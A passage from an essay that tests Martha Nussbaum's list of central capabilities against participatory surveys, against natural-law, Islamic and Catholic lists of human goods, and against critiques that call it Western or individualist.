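The children in Florence answered three versions of the question, and the results for the less popular items differed widely. When the question was open, only 4% mentioned religion and identity, but 82% called it important or very important when interviewers asked about it directly. Mobility rose from 4% to 88% between the same two versions. When the children had to pick the three most important opportunities, none of them chose mobility.

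A low score on an open question is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about something. High scores on prompted questions are weak evidence too, because a child can agree that one more good thing is important without giving anything up. More than 80% of the children endorsed every one of the 14 items that interviewers asked about. Most of Nussbaum's ten capabilities would probably score about as high if interviewers read them to people around the world, but this would tell us little about what people would give up for them.

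People answering an open question may also skip whatever they take for granted. Greco and colleagues compare their results with a British list, drawn from interviews with adults, that has no item for adequate food. They suggest that people in a rich country assume they will eat. The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* study included civil peace, but the women in Malawi did not mention it, and their country had seen no recent armed conflict. Van der Boor, Dowrick and White (2020) held focus groups with 16 refugee women in Liverpool and found that they considered legal security one of three things necessary for a good life. Someone whose right to remain in the country had never been in doubt might not think to mention it.

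This makes gaps in a list hard to interpret. Women in Mchinji may not care about politics, or may have so little influence over it that it did not occur to them as part of a good life. Asking them directly would help, but their answers would have the weakness of prompted ones.

Researchers also have to sort what people say. In Florence, the interviewers carried a list of 14 capabilities that one of the researchers had drawn up beforehand, partly from Nussbaum's work. They did not show it to the children, but they marked each answer against it. About 20 children gave answers that did not seem to fit, and the interviewers recorded four new categories. The researchers later absorbed all four into the original 14, placing national identity, for example, under "religion and identity". The final list therefore had the same headings as the original, and some of its resemblance to Nussbaum's list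 comes from the researchers' own choices.

Greco and colleagues drew their headings from the discussions, which leaves more room for unexpected answers such as good conduct. The Yawuru project went further by starting from a Yawuru concept and letting Yawuru people choose the measures. One person's remark about sharing a catch of fish with both sides of the family became a survey question about whether people had shared fish or bush food in the last month. Yap and Yu (2016), in *Operationalising the capability approach*, see this as using the freedom Sen left by not prescribing a list.

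The Yawuru list is also the hardest to match to Nussbaum's ten capabilities, because liyan belongs under several of them and people can pass it to each other. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that other studies might have found less agreement with Nussbaum if they had also begun with local concepts.

### Who gets to answer

Greco and colleagues chose group discussions because some women are reluctant to be interviewed alone or feel they have little to say. A group can help people work out what they think, but it can also keep them quiet, especially when the moderator asks everyone to agree at the end. In one discussion, a participant described being divorced or unmarried as a bad life. A woman who wanted to leave her husband might not have disagreed in front of the neighbours. Clark prefers individual interviews partly because power relations affect what people say in small groups.

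The choice of participants matters at least as much. Every woman in the Malawi study had recently had a baby, and 91% were married, so they would naturally talk about spacing births and looking after children. Sixty per cent had also attended a women's group, and the groups the researchers wanted to evaluate existed to improve the health of mothers and babies. Men or older women in the same villages might have produced a different list.

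Nearly all the delegates in Florence named education, as one would expect from campaigners against child labour and for universal education. According to their closing declaration, some selected children could not come because Italy refused them visas, and these children were from regions where child labour is most common. Nobody who answered the open question named work as an opportunity a child should have. But in a later discussion among eight South Asian delegates, one girl proposed paid work as a capability for 15- to 17-year-olds. Not all the others agreed, but the researchers added it to the results for that age group.

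Biggeri and colleagues conclude that the children's views do not seem to differ across cultural and economic divides, because children from richer and poorer countries named the same 14 categories. This is a low standard, since a few children in each group were enough to meet it. The samples are small, but some of the percentages differ too much to ignore. Of the children from developing countries, 38% put leisure among their top three, compared with 8% of those from developed countries. In answer to the open question, 29% of children from developed countries named bodily safety, compared with 7% of those from developing countries.

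### Have people learned to want less?

Adaptive preferences could distort all these lists, because people who have never had something may not ask for it. But the women in Malawi had plainly not adapted to everything. They said beatings were common but did not consider them acceptable. One woman, speaking of men who beat their wives for no reason, said "everybody deserves to be respected". Another complained about husbands who forbid their wives to do business but won't even buy them a piece of cloth.

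Caring for a husband is less clearly something the women valued. They described it as part of being a respectable wife, but they also expected violence if they failed at it. A woman may at once love her husband, fear him, and want her neighbours' good opinion. If she says that looking after him is part of a good life, her answer alone doesn't show how much of it comes from fear.

Children who had worked were less likely than the others to put freedom from exploitation among their top three opportunities (17% compared with 36%). This would fit the idea that hardship had lowered their demands. But some delegates said that a child's work can support a household in need, and children who had worked may instead have known more about what a family loses when a child stops earning.

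Researchers have tried to correct for adaptation. Biggeri and colleagues asked children first how important each opportunity had been in their own lives, and then how important it was for children in general, so that the children would separate the two. Clark looked for inconsistencies between people's answers to open and closed questions. He found little sign of distortion, and thinks that the struggle against apartheid had given most South Africans clear views about what they had reason to value. Comparing answers in this way would identify people who were confused or undecided, but not those who had adapted thoroughly, because their answers would be consistent.

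Adaptation may also affect how much people think is enough, even when they name the same capabilities as everyone else. Clark and Qizilbash found in *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa* that some South Africans set very tough standards for counting anyone as poor. Two people could both list housing while one means a brick house and the other a shack that keeps out the rain. If adaptation has this effect, surveys are a safer guide to which capabilities belong on a list than to where the thresholds should be.

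People's tendency to adapt their preferences to their circumstances generally casts more doubt on what they leave out of a list than on what they include. A woman who demands respect after years of being denied it has not adapted that preference to her circumstances. Her demand is much stronger evidence that she values respect than her silence about voting is that voting doesn't matter to her.

### What agreement between the studies proves

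Greco and colleagues think that the similarities between their list and others point to core aspects of life that people consider a minimum for human dignity. This is plausible for health, safety, learning, relationships and respect, which mothers in Malawi and Yawuru adults in Broome both value even though they live very differently. Surveys of the general population also find agreement. In *Perceptions of a good life*, Willroth, Pfund and colleagues questioned 4,041 Americans and 381 Japanese people and found that both groups considered some of the same factors important.

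The studies are less independent than the geographic distances between them suggest, though, because most of the researchers worked within the capability approach and knew Nussbaum's list. General headings also make agreement easy, since the same word can cover different things. In Mchinji, for example, respect is largely something a woman earns through good conduct, while the Yawuru survey asked about it alongside discrimination and whether others value one's opinions.

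People can agree on what makes their own lives good and still disagree about what everyone is owed. Women in Mchinji said that practising witchcraft makes a person's life defective, partly because others always speak badly of her. They clearly value respect, but they may not think that a woman with a reputation for witchcraft deserves it. Under Nussbaum's list, that woman has the same claim to safety and equal standing as her neighbours, and she probably needs it more than they do. To find out whether the people of Mchinji accept the list, someone would have to ask them whether she has that claim.

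## How does the list compare with religious and natural-law lists of human goods?

Most of the researchers who collected lists in Malawi, Florence and Broome already knew Nussbaum's list, which may have influenced theirs. Theologians and jurists were listing human goods centuries before her, so her influence can't explain any agreement between their lists and hers, but a shared debt to Aristotle might. Nussbaum took her first method from Aristotle. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote commentaries on him, and Muslim scholars had studied him before Aquinas did.

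### Natural law

For Aquinas, natural law is the set of basic principles of action that people can know by reason. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* explains that these principles bind everyone who shares human nature. In *The Natural Law*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas observes that everyone who acts is pursuing something that seems good. The first principle is therefore to do and pursue good and to avoid evil. To find out what is good, he looks at what people are naturally inclined towards:

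- Like everything that exists, human beings tend to preserve themselves, so whatever protects life is good.
- Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young.
- As rational beings, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and avoid offending the people they live with.

Aquinas thinks the first principles are the same for everyone but that detailed rules have exceptions. For example, people should normally return what someone has left in their keeping, but not if the owner wants to use it against their country. He also thinks that passion or bad habits can stop people from seeing a rule, as with the ancient Germans, who according to Julius Caesar saw nothing wrong with banditry.

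Nussbaum's theory has counterparts to both in its ideas of local realization and adaptive preferences. A theorist who blames bad habits, like one who calls a preference adaptive, may be dismissing people who have thought about the matter and disagree.

The legal philosopher John Finnis revived this tradition in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He later added marriage.

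In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis denies that Aquinas deduced the goods from facts about human nature. On his reading, people first understand the goods through experience, and learn from them what human nature is. A child who asks questions enjoys getting answers and is disappointed when she gets none. At some point she realises that knowledge is worth having, for her and for anyone else. She hasn't deduced this from anything more basic, and Finnis calls such principles self-evident.

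Finnis's account helps with cruelty, which was a problem for Nussbaum's early argument from human nature. Cruelty may be a common inclination, but Finnis can say that it aims at nothing intelligibly good. He also rejects the idea that the human good must be something only humans do, since health is worth just as much to us even though other animals can be healthy too.

Finnis says that a principle may be self-evident only to people with enough experience of the subject, so a self-evident principle need not be obvious. He has a further argument for knowledge, which is that someone who seriously maintains that truth isn't worth knowing presumably thinks that this particular truth is worth knowing. No such argument works for marriage. If a single woman with good friends says that marriage is just one kind of friendship, Finnis can answer that she lacks the experience to see otherwise, and it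 is hard to know what would show him wrong.

*Justification in Finnis' Natural Law Theory* (2000) asks whether Finnis's appeal to self-evidence overcomes the difficulty of justifying any theory of law. Nussbaum can't prove her most secure judgments either, but under reflective equilibrium she must give one up if it conflicts enough with her other judgments.

### Joining Finnis to the capabilities approach

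Alkire and Black (1997) proposed using Finnis's work to improve Nussbaum's theory in *A practical reasoning theory of development ethics*, published five years before *Valuing Freedoms*. Several critics had complained that Nussbaum described the good life too fully and moved too quickly from that description to what governments must do. One of them, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, wanted more room for people to reach their own moral conclusions.

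Alkire and Black like Finnis's theory because it separates the basic goods from the moral principles that govern how people may pursue them. The goods are reasons for action that everyone shares, and on their own they are "premoral". A man who steals medicine for his daughter and a doctor who prescribes it both act for the sake of life. Each community works out the details of the moral principles in its own circumstances. People could therefore agree on the goods before they agreed on a morality.

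A premoral list is easier to agree on, but only because it leaves open what society owes people. It can help an evaluator remember to ask about friendship and religion as well as income, and Alkire later drew on Finnis's goods this way in Pakistan. But when a woman's husband forbids her to work, a government needs moral principles to decide what society owes her, and Finnis and Nussbaum disagree about those principles.

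The two lists also serve different purposes. Sławiński's comparison of them, *Etyczny pluralizm a wartości uniwersalne*, notes that Nussbaum makes political demands and gives only a partial account of the good. Finnis and his collaborators have a full ethical theory, which they have applied to law, war and government.

### The five necessities of Islamic law

Medieval Muslim jurists asked what purposes (*maqasid*) the commands and prohibitions of Sharia serve. *Towards a Maqasid al-Shariah based Development Index* describes how scholars surveyed these rules and concluded that essentially all of them protect one of five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property.

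Al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian who died in 1111, connected each of the five with a rule. He thought that punishing murder protects life, banning wine protects the intellect, punishing adultery protects lineage, punishing theft protects property, and punishing people who spread heresy protects religion.

The theory's most influential version comes from al-Shatibi, a jurist in Muslim Spain who died in 1388. According to Hashem, in *Maqasid al-Shariah*, most later work is a variation on it. Al-Shatibi ranked the law's aims in three levels, with the five necessities first, then needs, whose absence causes hardship, and then luxuries, such as perfume and home decoration. Auda (2025), in *What are Maqāṣid al-Shariah?*, likens this ranking to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Auda's own list of necessities includes a sixth, honour, so not all scholars treat the number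 five as fixed.

Neither Nussbaum nor Finnis has such a ranking. Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* explains that in Finnis's school of thought, the basic goods have no common measure by which to rank them. Play is therefore as basic as life for Finnis, but al-Shatibi's scheme would presumably place play well below life.

Because the jurists found the purposes by studying the rules, it is hard to use the purposes to criticise the rules. The Qur'an gives a daughter half a son's share of an inheritance. A jurist who learns what protecting property means from rules like this one is unlikely to conclude that this protection requires equal shares. Modern reformers also reason in the other direction, asking whether an old rule still serves its purpose, but to do this they need an understanding of the purpose that doesn't come entirely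 from the rule.

Some economists have turned the five necessities into a framework for measuring development. *Human well-being, morality and the economy* matches them with five kinds of well-being: spiritual; physical and psychological; intellectual; familial and social; and material. In *The integrated development index*, Amin and colleagues (2021) argue that Muslim countries need a model of development with a spiritual dimension, and cite Malaysia as evidence that economic progress and a renewal of Islamic values can go together.

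Religion is the hardest of the five to measure. It is fairly easy to count how many people pray and much harder to find out whether they are free not to. If an index counted prayer, a government could raise its score by pressuring people to pray, which would violate Nussbaum's list.

### Integral human development

In 1967 Pope Paul VI published *Populorum Progressio*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) about development. Louis-Joseph Lebret, a priest and economist who had travelled widely in newly independent countries, drafted it. Paul VI called for "integral" development, meaning the development of every person and of the whole person. In *The concept of development*, Deneulin (2021) traces the word "integral" to Maritain, who wanted a humanism that was open to God. Paul VI counted love, friendship, prayer and contemplation as part of a fully human life.

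Catholic teaching has no fixed list of goods. The popes draw on scripture, earlier teaching and the experience of poor communities. Deneulin notes that the goods they identify include many of Sen's examples, such as health, knowledge and taking part in community life.

The popes go further than Sen or Nussbaum in telling people how to use their freedom. Nussbaum's list gives no grounds for criticizing a rich man who is healthy, well educated and free, pays his taxes and obeys the law, but cares only about himself. Paul VI would have called his condition "moral poverty".

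According to Reading Religion's *Integral Human Development*, social scientists have turned to Catholic teaching partly because the capability approach is vague about what makes a life valuable. Nussbaum leaves this vague so that believers and unbelievers can both accept her list.

Catholic teaching also refers to the common good, which John Paul II described in 1987 as the good "of all and of each individual", not whatever benefits most people. Deneulin (2021), in *Anthropological visions*, recalls that Alan García, a former president of Peru, said 400,000 opponents of mining had no right to undermine the good of 28 million Peruvians. On John Paul II's definition, the good of those 400,000 people is part of the common good, so a government can't disregard their good just because they are outnumbered. This is close to Nussbaum's principle that a society owes each capability to each person.

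### The lists side by side

The natural-law column combines the goods named by Aquinas and Finnis, and the Catholic column picks out goods that popes have named in encyclicals.

| Central capability | Natural law | Five necessities | Catholic teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Life | Life | Life |
| Bodily health | Part of life | Part of life | Food, water, housing and medical care |
| Bodily integrity | Part of life, without sexual or reproductive choice | Part of life, without sexual or reproductive choice | Freedom from violence, without reproductive choice |
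| Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge; aesthetic experience | Intellect | Knowledge; wonder at beauty |
| Emotions | No separate item | No separate item | Giving and receiving love |
| Practical reason | Practical reasonableness | Part of intellect | Shaping one's own life |
| Affiliation | Friendship; living in society | Honour, on Auda's list | Solidarity; social friendship |
| Other species | No separate item | No separate item | Love and care for all creation |
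| Play | Play | No separate item | Rest |
| Control over one's environment | No separate item | Property | Taking part in the community; decent work; property, with a duty to share |
| No item of its own on Nussbaum's list | Religion; marriage and bringing up children | Religion; lineage | Openness to God |

The list matches religious and natural-law lists most closely on life, health and knowledge. Concern for other species has a clear counterpart only in Catholic teaching, where it became prominent only recently. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis admitted that Christians had often misread Genesis in a way that encouraged people to exploit nature.

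Some of the items that seem to match do so only loosely. Al-Ghazali protected the intellect by banning wine, whereas Nussbaum wants education and free expression. His rule against theft protects whatever people already own, while her item on property requires that women be able to own things on equal terms with men. A government could therefore enforce his rule without letting widows inherit their houses.

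### Religion as a good and as a liberty

A person who never prays is missing something good according to the older religious and natural-law lists, but not according to Nussbaum's, provided that he was free to pray.

People who agree that religion is good for people can still disagree about what the law should do about it. Aquinas accepted the execution of heretics, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. This disagreement matters most to people who give up their faith. Classical Muslim jurists generally thought that apostasy deserved death, a view many modern Muslim scholars reject. Nussbaum's list protects people who leave their religion, whether or not they were right to leave.

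Nussbaum discussed religious liberty with several Catholic scholars at a symposium on her book *Liberty of Conscience*. In *Reply*, Nussbaum (2009) agrees with one of them that a person's conscience deserves respect even when the person uses it wrongly. Aquinas also taught that people must follow their conscience even when it is mistaken. A Catholic can therefore regard religion as a good in itself and still support the liberty on Nussbaum's list.

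They may disagree about how far a church's liberty extends. Nussbaum would let the Catholic Church ordain only men, since freedom of religion requires some independence for churches. But she thinks American Catholic universities that require their presidents to be priests should either face anti-discrimination law or lose their tax exemption. A Catholic who sees running a university as part of the Church's mission might reasonably think the Church's liberty should cover its universities too.

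### Family and lineage

Raising children is a basic good for Aquinas, and lineage is one of the five necessities in Islamic legal theory. Nussbaum treats family life as one form of affiliation and assigns entitlements to individuals rather than families.

In the 2009 *Reply*, Nussbaum defends this choice with an example from India, where Hindus, Muslims, Parsis and Christians have separate laws on marriage and inheritance. Christian women there could not divorce a husband for cruelty until 2001, because clergy from many denominations first had to agree to ask Parliament for the change. This is a good reason to deny religious leaders power over family law, but not to leave family life off a list of goods. She could add being able to bring up one's children, which the women in Mchinji also valued, and still give the entitlement to each parent.

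Finnis would not accept that addition as a substitute for marriage, which he describes as a union between a man and a woman. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas calls sex between men a vice contrary to nature. Nussbaum's item on affiliation, by contrast, rules out discrimination based on sexual orientation. She argues in the *Reply* that disgust, more than religious principle, drives opposition to same-sex marriage. That may be true of many opponents, but a claim about their motives doesn't refute Finnis's argument from the good of marriage.

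Catholic teaching values the family but has not always paid attention to women's health. Deneulin, who is sympathetic to the tradition, observed in 2021 that no encyclical had yet used the term "gender inequality". She also found no discussion of maternal mortality in the tradition's official documents, though more than 800 women die in childbirth every day. Nussbaum's list does better here because it includes reproductive health.

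### Reproductive choice

Unlike the older lists, Nussbaum's includes choice in reproduction. Yet supporters of all four lists can object if a government sterilises a woman against her will. Nussbaum would say the government has taken away the woman's choice about her own body. A Catholic could say it has attacked the good of having children, and a Muslim jurist could say it has damaged lineage.

Now suppose a woman with four children asks for the operation. Nussbaum does not object, because the woman chose it. Catholic teaching still forbids it, and a jurist concerned about lineage has at least some reason to oppose it. All three condemn the forced operation, but their reasons lead to different answers once the woman consents.

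The older traditions disagree with each other too. In 1968, Paul VI condemned artificial contraception. Al-Ghazali counted lineage as a necessity but allowed couples to avoid pregnancy by withdrawal. Classical Muslim jurists disagreed about abortion during the first 120 days, after which many believed the foetus has a soul. So putting lineage on a list doesn't settle which choices a woman may make.

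A Catholic who considers contraception a sin can still accept a law that lets other people buy it, much as the Amish accept other people's right to vote. Abortion is different because Catholics who regard the foetus as a human being believe that abortion has a victim, and Finnis reads Aquinas as holding that it is always wrong to intend to kill an innocent human being. Telling these Catholics that they are free not to have an abortion doesn't answer their objection, just as the freedom not to steal doesn't answer an objection to theft.

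Nussbaum's 2009 *Reply* is about religious liberty and does not discuss reproductive choice, but it makes "some type of sentience," along with active striving, a condition for having full entitlements. An early embryo is not sentient, so by this standard it seems to have no claim under her list. Nussbaum doesn't draw that conclusion, and many Catholics would reject the standard.

Nussbaum and the popes both appeal to human dignity, but they mean slightly different things by it. Catholics connect it with the belief that God made human beings in his image. Nussbaum says that her account owes most to the ancient Stoics and to later, mainly Protestant, thinkers. The Stoics held that all people, whether male or female, slave or free, are equal because they can all make choices. Nussbaum adds that dignity is hard to pin down and of little use until someone defines it, and she complains that people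 sometimes use it to cut off debate about stem cell research.

The Catholic Church's change of mind about religious freedom is an encouraging precedent for the consensus that Nussbaum hopes will develop. She thinks that Catholic thought has mostly arrived at the same basic rights as her own tradition, from a different starting point. Catholics were able to accept religious freedom by applying their own idea of dignity to people of other faiths. But when they apply that idea to abortion, many conclude that the law should protect the foetus, so there is much less reason to expect agreement on this part of the list.

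## Is the list a Western view presented as a human one?

Catholics and Muslims who reject Nussbaum's view of reproduction needn't object to universal lists, since they think their own lists hold for everyone. Other critics object that her list is merely Western. Some mean that no moral standard holds outside the culture it came from. Others mean that the list gives too much weight to individuals and too little to communities, or that Western academics have no right to judge the rest of the world. These objections need separate answers, because any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

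### The loom and the goddess

Nussbaum began *Human Functioning and Social Justice*, her 1992 defence of essentialism, with stories from a conference. An American economist admired a rural part of India because people there lived by the same values at home and at work. For example, a menstruating woman could not enter the kitchen or the room with the looms, because people believed she would pollute them. Sen, who grew up in Bengal, objected that the custom degraded women and restricted their freedom. A French anthropologist told him that nobody has a privileged position from which to judge, and that he was bringing Western values into India.

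The same anthropologist then regretted that the British had brought smallpox vaccination to India and so destroyed the cult of Sitala, a goddess people prayed to for protection from the disease. Someone replied that it is surely better to live than to die. The anthropologist answered that Western medicine is wrong to treat life and death as opposites.

The anthropologist had a better case for relativism than the story suggests. In *Smallpox in Two Systems of Knowledge*, Apffel Marglin (1987) describes how Indians protected themselves before vaccination. An inoculator pricked a healthy person's skin with matter from a smallpox sore while praying to the goddess. The person usually had a mild illness and was then immune. British doctors who surveyed the eastern provinces in 1850 put coverage at 81%. The colonial government banned the practice in 1865 and made vaccination compulsory in several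 provinces, although the vaccine kept badly in the heat. People resisted in the goddess's name. Her cult survived, and in the 1980s, after smallpox had disappeared, tens of thousands attended her annual festival in an industrial suburb of Calcutta.

People who inoculated most of their neighbours plainly wanted to avoid dying of smallpox. Apffel Marglin argues that traditional Oriyas, the people of Orissa, see death as part of a cycle of renewal, but they could believe that and still protect their children. The history therefore supports Nussbaum on the value of health and Apffel Marglin on the ban, which took away a protection that people trusted. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, call this kind of loss "object failure", in which people still value something but can no longer get it, as opposed to "value rejection", in which they stop valuing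 it, perhaps for good reasons. The ban did have a medical justification, because inoculated people, unlike vaccinated people, could infect others with smallpox.

The looms are a harder case for Nussbaum. The inoculators and the British doctors both wanted to prevent smallpox, but someone who defends the taboo may think that keeping the loom pure matters more than a woman's freedom to work.

### Culture, diversity and paternalism

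In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum answers three arguments against applying one set of values everywhere. One is the argument from culture, which says that India has its own ideals for women, such as modesty, obedience and self-sacrifice, and that outsiders shouldn't assume a woman can't live well by them. Nussbaum replies that her list lets a woman live this way as long as she has other real options. She also points out that people within a culture disagree, and that cultures often borrow ideas, as China did from Marx, who wrote in London. If a foreign idea is better than the local one, it is hard to see why people should keep the local one just because it is local. Most traditions also regard their own norms as true for everyone, so someone who follows local norms will usually have to reject relativism.

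The argument from diversity is that cultures are like languages. The world would be poorer without Breton or Cornish, and perhaps also if any system of values died out. Nussbaum answers that some customs harm people, which languages don't do. Domestic violence isn't worth preserving just because it is old. People need a standard for telling which customs are harmful before they can decide which ones deserve protection, so the argument gives them a reason to look for universal values.

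The argument from paternalism is that people should judge for themselves what is good for them. Nussbaum agrees, and says that anyone who argues this way has already accepted as a universal value that everyone should have the opportunity to choose. Traditional norms often deny women that opportunity. Nussbaum admits that a constitution banning caste discrimination overrides people who want to discriminate, but any bill of rights does something similar.

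Together these answers refute the view that people ought to follow their own society's norms. A weaver who thinks the taboo is unfair belongs to her society as much as the people who enforce it, so she can't use this view to decide whose norms to follow. The answers also refute the popular idea that relativism is the tolerant position, because anyone who says that all societies should tolerate each other is recommending one value to all of them.

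These arguments do not refute the view that a moral judgment is true only relative to certain basic commitments. Someone who holds this view can campaign against the taboo alongside Nussbaum and still accept that a person with different commitments may approve of it without being mistaken.

Nussbaum and Sen come fairly close to this view. They imagine doctors in heaven who work out what health is without knowing anything about human pain, and who then tell hungry children that hunger is health. Nussbaum and Sen argue that such doctors must be wrong, because an account of health has to fit what people feel and need. A doctor can correct her patients, but only by showing them something that would convince them if they listened and understood. Nussbaum and Sen think ethical truth depends on human life in the same way.

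Their test works for hunger, but it is less clear that it works for the looms, because a man might listen carefully to the weaver and still think that purity matters more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, communitarian philosophers, who hold that moral norms belong to particular communities, argue that universal theories are either too thin to be useful or contain hidden premises that not everyone shares. Nussbaum states her premise that women and men are equal openly, but not everyone shares it. Relativism is therefore a weak objection to her claims about food and health, and a stronger one to the items that depend on equality.

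### Each person as an end

Someone who thinks some values hold everywhere may still doubt that Nussbaum has found the right ones. Critics often complain that her list suits people who think of themselves as individuals first.

Nussbaum (2003) insists that each person is an end, and that nobody is "a mere adjunct or means to the ends of others". Her main reason is that families and communities have often treated women as means. The principle concerns who has a claim on society, so it doesn't imply that people are selfish or can manage alone.

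Ogonegbu and Ogelenya (2025), in *Reframing Development*, argue that the capabilities approach assumes that people plan their lives alone. They say that people in African settings often make moral decisions together with elders and in light of custom, and that Nussbaum's item on practical reason leaves this out. They want to measure development partly by "communal functionings", such as social harmony and contributing to the common good. In their view, a young person who gives up an ambition in order to care for elderly relatives is no less free, and is morally mature.

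But someone who consults her elders is still using practical reason. Whether the young carer is free depends on what would have happened if she had refused. If her family would have thrown her out, praising her maturity hides her lack of choice. Harmony is a similarly risky measure, since a village may be peaceful when its women are afraid to complain. The women in Mchinji, Malawi, wanted both good relations with their neighbours and some control over their own lives, so harmony and autonomy do not always conflict.

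D'Amato (2017), in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*, goes much further. He calls the liberal humanism of existing capability theories "quite provincial" and wants groups to take the place that individuals have in Sen's and Nussbaum's versions. Aid workers would help a community gain whatever capabilities it had collectively chosen, even if its members lacked equal freedoms and had not made the choice democratically. Aid would not depend on whether the recipients accepted individual freedom or democracy.

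This is good advice about aid. A clinic shouldn't turn away patients because the village council has no women on it, and Nussbaum could agree, since she doesn't think her list justifies sanctions. It is much weaker as an account of justice, because someone has to say what the community has chosen. Suppose the men who run a village ask for a pump to irrigate their cash crops, while the women, who have no say, would rather have a well near their homes. An aid worker who pays for the pump has helped the men overrule the women. D'Amato also grants that almost everyone shares the basic liberal-democratic values in some form, which makes it odd to call them provincial, though he adds that the institutions that embody them are found mostly in rich countries.

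### Ubuntu

A more promising proposal keeps the dignity of individuals and gives relationships a larger place. Hoffmann and Metz (2017), in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?*, draw on ubuntu, a southern African word for humanness that is often explained with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Hoffmann and Metz interpret it to mean that people live well by prizing relationships of care and cooperation, which are good in themselves. They acknowledge that ubuntu is one African tradition among several and that some interpretations give basic rights only to groups.

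Hoffmann and Metz build their theory on a remark from a 2007 gathering about ubuntu, where an elder told one of them that she hated being poor because she couldn't share with others. A parent without clean water goes thirsty, but she also has to watch her children go thirsty, and she can't help them with their homework while she is queuing at a tap. Hoffmann and Metz conclude that every important capability is partly an ability to relate to other people. Nussbaum, by contrast, lists affiliation separately from bodily health.

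Hoffmann and Metz also argue that a capability is "marred" if someone gains it at other people's expense. Many large white-owned farms in South Africa have plenty of water because the apartheid state diverted it away from the African "homelands". These farmers can still drink and irrigate, so it seems clearer to say that they have the capability and benefit from an injustice. But Hoffmann and Metz have noticed a gap in Nussbaum's thresholds, which show how far a household falls short but not who took its water.

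The affiliation item on Nussbaum's list meets much of Hoffmann and Metz's point, since it covers showing concern for others as well as receiving it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that affiliation and practical reason run through all the other capabilities. She can therefore agree that water matters partly because it lets people look after each other. She can't add the idea that someone who cares for nobody has failed to become a real person, because a state that adopted this ideal of character would be adopting a comprehensive doctrine. Supporters of ubuntu can hold the ideal and still accept the list. Hoffmann and Metz even agree with Robeyns that the usual charge of individualism is irrelevant, although they mainly have Sen's version in mind and say that their argument is more of a challenge to a fixed list.

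### Collective capabilities and nature

Many capabilities depend on other people. Hoffmann and Metz describe a farmer who learns crop prices from a friend with internet access. They also describe a Dalit woman, from one of India's lowest castes, who has a legal right to use the village well but may face persecution if she does. If other Dalits go to the well too, she may be safe. In both cases other people make the capability possible, but an individual still gains it. Sen prefers to treat these as individual capabilities that depend on society.

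The last speaker of a language has nobody to speak it with, so she no longer has the capability to converse in it. Nussbaum could say that this loss falls under affiliation on her list, and that seems right, but a government can't restore a language to one person at a time. It has to support a community, for instance by paying for schools that teach in the language. Land can be similar, as with the Yawuru, who want a say over their country as a people. So a claim may belong to individuals even when it can only be satisfied through a group, and Nussbaum's list would be better if she added this point.

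In Māori thought, people share a genealogy (*whakapapa*) with rivers, mountains and forests and have duties to care for them. The Māori philosopher Krushil Watene argues in *Valuing Nature* (2016) that the capability approach has trouble making room for this way of valuing nature. Nussbaum's item on other species is about what human beings are able to do. She has separately argued that animals have entitlements of their own because they are sentient, but that argument does not extend to rivers.

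In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in a settlement with the Māori people of the river. Nobody could derive that law from Nussbaum's list, but a country could accept both. The two would conflict if, for example, a dam on the river could bring electricity to people below the threshold. Nussbaum could count the harm to Māori who care about the river, but not a wrong to the river itself. The list's treatment of nature is therefore more incomplete than mistaken, and the omission matters most when someone treats the list as a full account of what is valuable.

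### Who judges whom?

The charge about power could stand even if every item on the list were correct. Apffel Marglin's main complaint about vaccination in India was that the people concerned had no voice, while officials were certain they knew what was good for them. Nussbaum's early work drew similar complaints, and Gasper warned in 1997 that its "top-table" style could antagonise people and cut short the debate she wanted. In another paper, Gasper introduces Thanh-Dam Truong's critique from East Asian and feminist thought. Truong warns against "a vertical form of persuasion" that could eliminate cultural diversity, and asks for a dialogue that changes both sides.

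Alison Jaggar's *Saving Amina* (2005) discusses an email petition for Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman sentenced to death by stoning for having a baby outside marriage. Jaggar thinks Western philosophers would help such women more by examining their own countries' role in an unjust world order than by posing as impartial judges of culture. Lawal's Nigerian lawyers won her appeal in an Islamic court in 2003, partly by arguing from Islamic law.

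Nussbaum and Sen had recommended this kind of argument in 1987 under the name of internal criticism. A critic immersed in a culture's way of life uses the culture's own resources to criticise part of it. They thought India had plenty of such resources. The Buddha gave reasons for agnosticism, and the Carvaka school, which is the subject of the whole first chapter of a fourteenth-century survey of Indian philosophies, rejected religion altogether. Western scholars, and Indian scholars influenced by them, had nevertheless often described Indian thought as essentially spiritual. So a critic who calls doubt about tradition "Western" may be repeating a colonial picture of India. Ganeri (2009), in *Intellectual India*, similarly thinks that Indians can draw on both orthodox and dissenting voices when they decide how to live.

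However, whether an idea counts as internal to a culture depends on where one draws the culture's boundary. A Sanskrit treatise on atheism may mean no more to a village weaver than Aristotle does. Indian traditions also include defences of caste, so anyone who favours the egalitarian arguments must already have a standard for choosing between them. The dissenters show that equality isn't foreign to India, but they don't show that it is right.

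Nussbaum had already published early versions of the list when she made her most intensive field trips to India in 1997 and 1998. The original list therefore didn't come from India, but she reports in *Women and Human Development* that conversations there led her to put more weight on bodily integrity, on property and employment, and on dignity and freedom from humiliation. This is a difficulty for critics who think of property as a Western preoccupation.

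Descriptions of the approach's origins differ even within one philosopher's work. Metz (2016), in *Recent philosophical approaches to social protection*, writes that engagement with the Global South, particularly India, substantially inspired it, but in *Relational normative economics* Metz counts capability among "characteristically Western and individualist values". The origin of an idea can't settle whether it is justified, though it is a good reason to check for bias.

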